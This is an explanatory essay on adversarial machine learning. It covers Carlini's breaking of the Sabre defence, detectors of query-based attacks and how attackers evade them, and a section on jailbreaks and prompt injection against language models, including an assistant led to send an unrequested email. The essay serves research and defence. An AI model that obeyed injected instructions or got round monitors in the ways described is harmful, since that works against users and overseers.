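Sabre, a defence by Diallo and Patras, appeared at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. It filters what it treats as noise out of an input, then passes the result to an adversarially trained network. Diallo and Patras reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time against Sabre and 29% of the time against the best earlier defence. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) corrected one line of Sabre's test code and reduced the defence's accuracy under attack to 0%.

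The error involved the kind of smooth substitute that Athalye's group had used to attack defences that had no useful gradient. Sabre's filter had a useful gradient, but the test code replaced it with one that treated the filter as if it did nothing, so the attack followed poor directions. Carlini fixed this by removing the substitute.

The 2019 checklist could also have exposed two problems in the paper's results. Diallo and Patras reported about 93% accuracy against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.5, enough to turn every picture grey. The network classified spoken commands more accurately under a 20-step attack (95.7%) than without one (83.6%). Carlini gave the checklist and images of the paper to GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, which identified both problems. He had told it which part of the paper to look at, so this doesn't show that it would have found them without that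 help.

Carlini says Diallo and Patras accepted that his correction reduced the accuracy to 0%, then released three more versions of the code. He broke each one with another small change.

| Version | Problem with the test | Carlini's change | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unnecessary substitute gradient | Removed it | 0% |
| Second | Rounding step with a gradient pointing the wrong way | Added a substitute | 0% |
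| Third | Rounding step with a gradient of zero | Ignored the rounding when computing the attack | 0% |
| Fourth | Standard attack made the network more accurate | Reversed the attack's direction | 4% |

For the second result, Carlini trained the network with the published code because no trained version was available. He also found the explanations for the changes inconsistent. Diallo and Patras first told him that rounding was a necessary part of the defence and that they had left it out by accident, but later said that the fourth version, which has no rounding, matched the original experiments.

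Carlini sent the Sabre team an early copy of his criticisms of the paper and printed their reply in full. They objected that "Generative models should not be used to judge research papers". They said accuracy was higher under attack because Sabre filters more strongly when it detects more noise, which also helps with noise already in the recordings. They agreed that an attacker could in theory turn every picture grey, but said no particular attack was guaranteed to find such a change.

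The Sabre paper used "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each input. It treated attacks designed specifically against Sabre as out of scope and left them for future work. It excluded attacks that don't use gradients because its threat model covered only attackers who use them.

Their objection to GPT-4 is reasonable, but Carlini had checked its answers himself. Noise could explain what a standard attack did to the recordings, but it can't explain a true worst case. An attacker can always leave an input unaltered, so worst-case accuracy can't exceed accuracy without an attack. Carlini answered the last point similarly, saying that an attacker who can compute gradients can also choose to ignore them. The printed reply covers his criticisms of the evaluation but not the four attacks.

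According to Carlini, this was the second defence with an obviously flawed evaluation that the symposium had accepted in two years. He thought reviewers preferred papers claiming near-perfect results to ones claiming a small improvement. The two papers show that reviewers at a leading security conference could miss mistakes that a public checklist had described five years earlier, but they are too few to show whether security conferences are better or worse than ICLR at judging defences.

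### Defences that few systems use

Carlini's other main regret is that the research changed little outside universities and laboratories. *Making Adversarial ML Practical* (Carlini, 2024), the abstract of a lecture given that February, lists defences that developers of the largest models did not use: adversarial training and randomized smoothing against adversarial examples, differential privacy to stop models memorising training data, removal of poisoned examples from that data, and protection against copying for models offered to the public.

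He blamed this largely on the attacks, which developers saw as effective in academic settings but not practical. His answer was to demonstrate attacks on large models already in use. In 2025, the Gmail team decided to adopt a defence after an attack on its own file-type model, which suggests that this approach can work. However, this is only one case, and the team had invited the test.

Other researchers thought the threat model was the problem. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) compared learning systems with other modern software, which also has unpredictable bugs and code too large for anyone to understand fully. Security engineers already protected such software without proving it free of bugs, and the paper recommended adapting four of their practices to machine learning.

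*Ares* (2022) introduced a simulator in which an attacker and a defender each learn a strategy over repeated rounds, because its designers thought the usual threat model gave practitioners no reason to care. Dalvi and colleagues had run a similar contest between a spammer and a filter in 2004.

### Attackers who can be caught

The IEEE SaTML conference gave adversarial machine learning research a dedicated venue. At its first meeting in 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues presented their study of what real attackers do. In 2024, *Evading black-box classifiers without breaking eggs*, by Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, was a runner-up for the conference's distinguished paper award, according to Carlini.

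The three researchers object to measuring an attack by its total number of queries. Most security classifiers look for bad content, so a query that the classifier flags can harm the attacker more than one it accepts. Suppose that one attack on a picture-sharing site needs 1,000 queries, of which the site flags 500, and another needs 5,000, of which it flags 50. If the site closes an account after every flagged upload, the first attack uses up 500 accounts and the second only 50. Like the 2004 spam model, this approach considers the attacker's costs, but it doesn't require anyone to put a price on changing a word.

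Eykholt and colleagues tested how easily a service could notice an attack in progress, using a detector that raises an alarm when a new query is very similar to one of the last 50. An attack usually sends many nearly identical pictures in a row, so the detector often notices it before it succeeds. The table shows how many of 100 attacks on CIFAR-10 pictures fooled the network before the detector raised an alarm. Without the detector, all 100 eventually succeeded.

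| Network | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41 | 24 |
| Adversarially trained | 7 | 13 |

The results support robust training more strongly than accuracy alone does. With the white-box attack, an attacker needs about three times as many queries to fool the adversarially trained network, which gives the detector more chances to catch the attack. Each defence makes the other more useful, so neither has to be perfect.

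The attacker can hide from the detector by sending ordinary pictures between the altered ones. With 35 ordinary pictures between each pair of attack rounds, about a quarter of the attacks succeeded, and with longer gaps almost all did. This requires more queries, and an attacker who misjudges the length of the detector's memory may trigger an alarm. The attacker could also divide the work among several accounts. The white-box part of the experiment assumes that the attacker runs every query through the monitored service.

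Eykholt and colleagues also found that some known attacks on products began with an ordinary security flaw. The email security company Proofpoint included its model's scores in the headers of the emails it scanned. Researchers sent it many emails, used the scores to train a surrogate model, and found messages that evaded the real detector. Removing the scores from the headers would have made this harder without changing the model.

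### Language models

Much of the field has since moved to language models. On Waseda University's list of papers, dozens of titles from August 2026 concern chatbots, AI agents or the documents such systems read. These include papers on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules, and on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will process, such as a web page.

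These attacks bring back some of the early security concerns. In a prompt injection, the attacker often has a definite goal, such as making an assistant send an email its owner didn't ask for, and a tester can check whether the email was sent. But the work has not all returned to security conferences. NeurIPS accepted several well-known studies of jailbreaks and their defences in 2024.

Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2025) argue that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the old ones. They first called their position paper, presented at ICML in 2026, "Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate". They later gave it a blunter title, "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress".

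Attacks on language models are harder to define because nobody has a formula for a harmful answer. With images, it made sense to limit how much an attacker could change the input, because the right label depends on the original picture. A language model should never give certain answers, whatever the input, so there is no original to stay close to and no obvious limit on what the attacker may write. Researchers also now consider attackers who retrain the model. This would make no sense with an image classifier, because anyone allowed to retrain it could make it inaccurate.

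The problem is harder to solve for text because an attacker can't change words by small amounts, as they can numbers. This makes gradients less useful, and in 2025 people working by hand still found stronger attacks than automatic methods did. Developers can't train a model against the worst attack if they can't search for it, so they train on attacks they already know about.

Evaluation is harder partly because researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. If a model gives 100 harmful answers and the judge detects 80, a defence that filters answers using a similar model may block those same 80. The judge then classifies the remaining 20 as harmless, and the researcher reports that no attack succeeded. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so another team may not be able to repeat the test.

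Rando and colleagues reviewed six research areas and found that only poisoning and backdoors had every difficulty on their list. One difficulty was the cost of training large models from scratch to see the effect of poisoned data. Souly and colleagues did this later in 2025 with models of up to 13 billion parameters, but larger models are still too expensive for most researchers to train.

Rando and colleagues also consider two objections to their view. Some researchers think the problems look harder only because the field has moved from toy versions to real security. Others point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but say that most models still fail against the strongest ones, and that rare failures matter more as models become more capable.

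They want researchers to state in each paper whether they are studying a real security weakness or trying to improve scientific understanding. Work on a real weakness can be useful without a precise definition of harm if the danger is clear. For scientific work, they recommend small, exactly defined problems, such as norm-bounded changes to images. Gilmer and colleagues had asked for much the same separation in 2018.

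The two kinds of work can also conflict. Many developers now surround a language model with filters and other safeguards, as Apruzzese and Eykholt recommended for learning systems in general. Rando and colleagues agree that these layers protect users. But a system with many hidden parts is much harder for outsiders to test than a single published network, and the 2019 guidelines depend on letting attackers see how a defence works.
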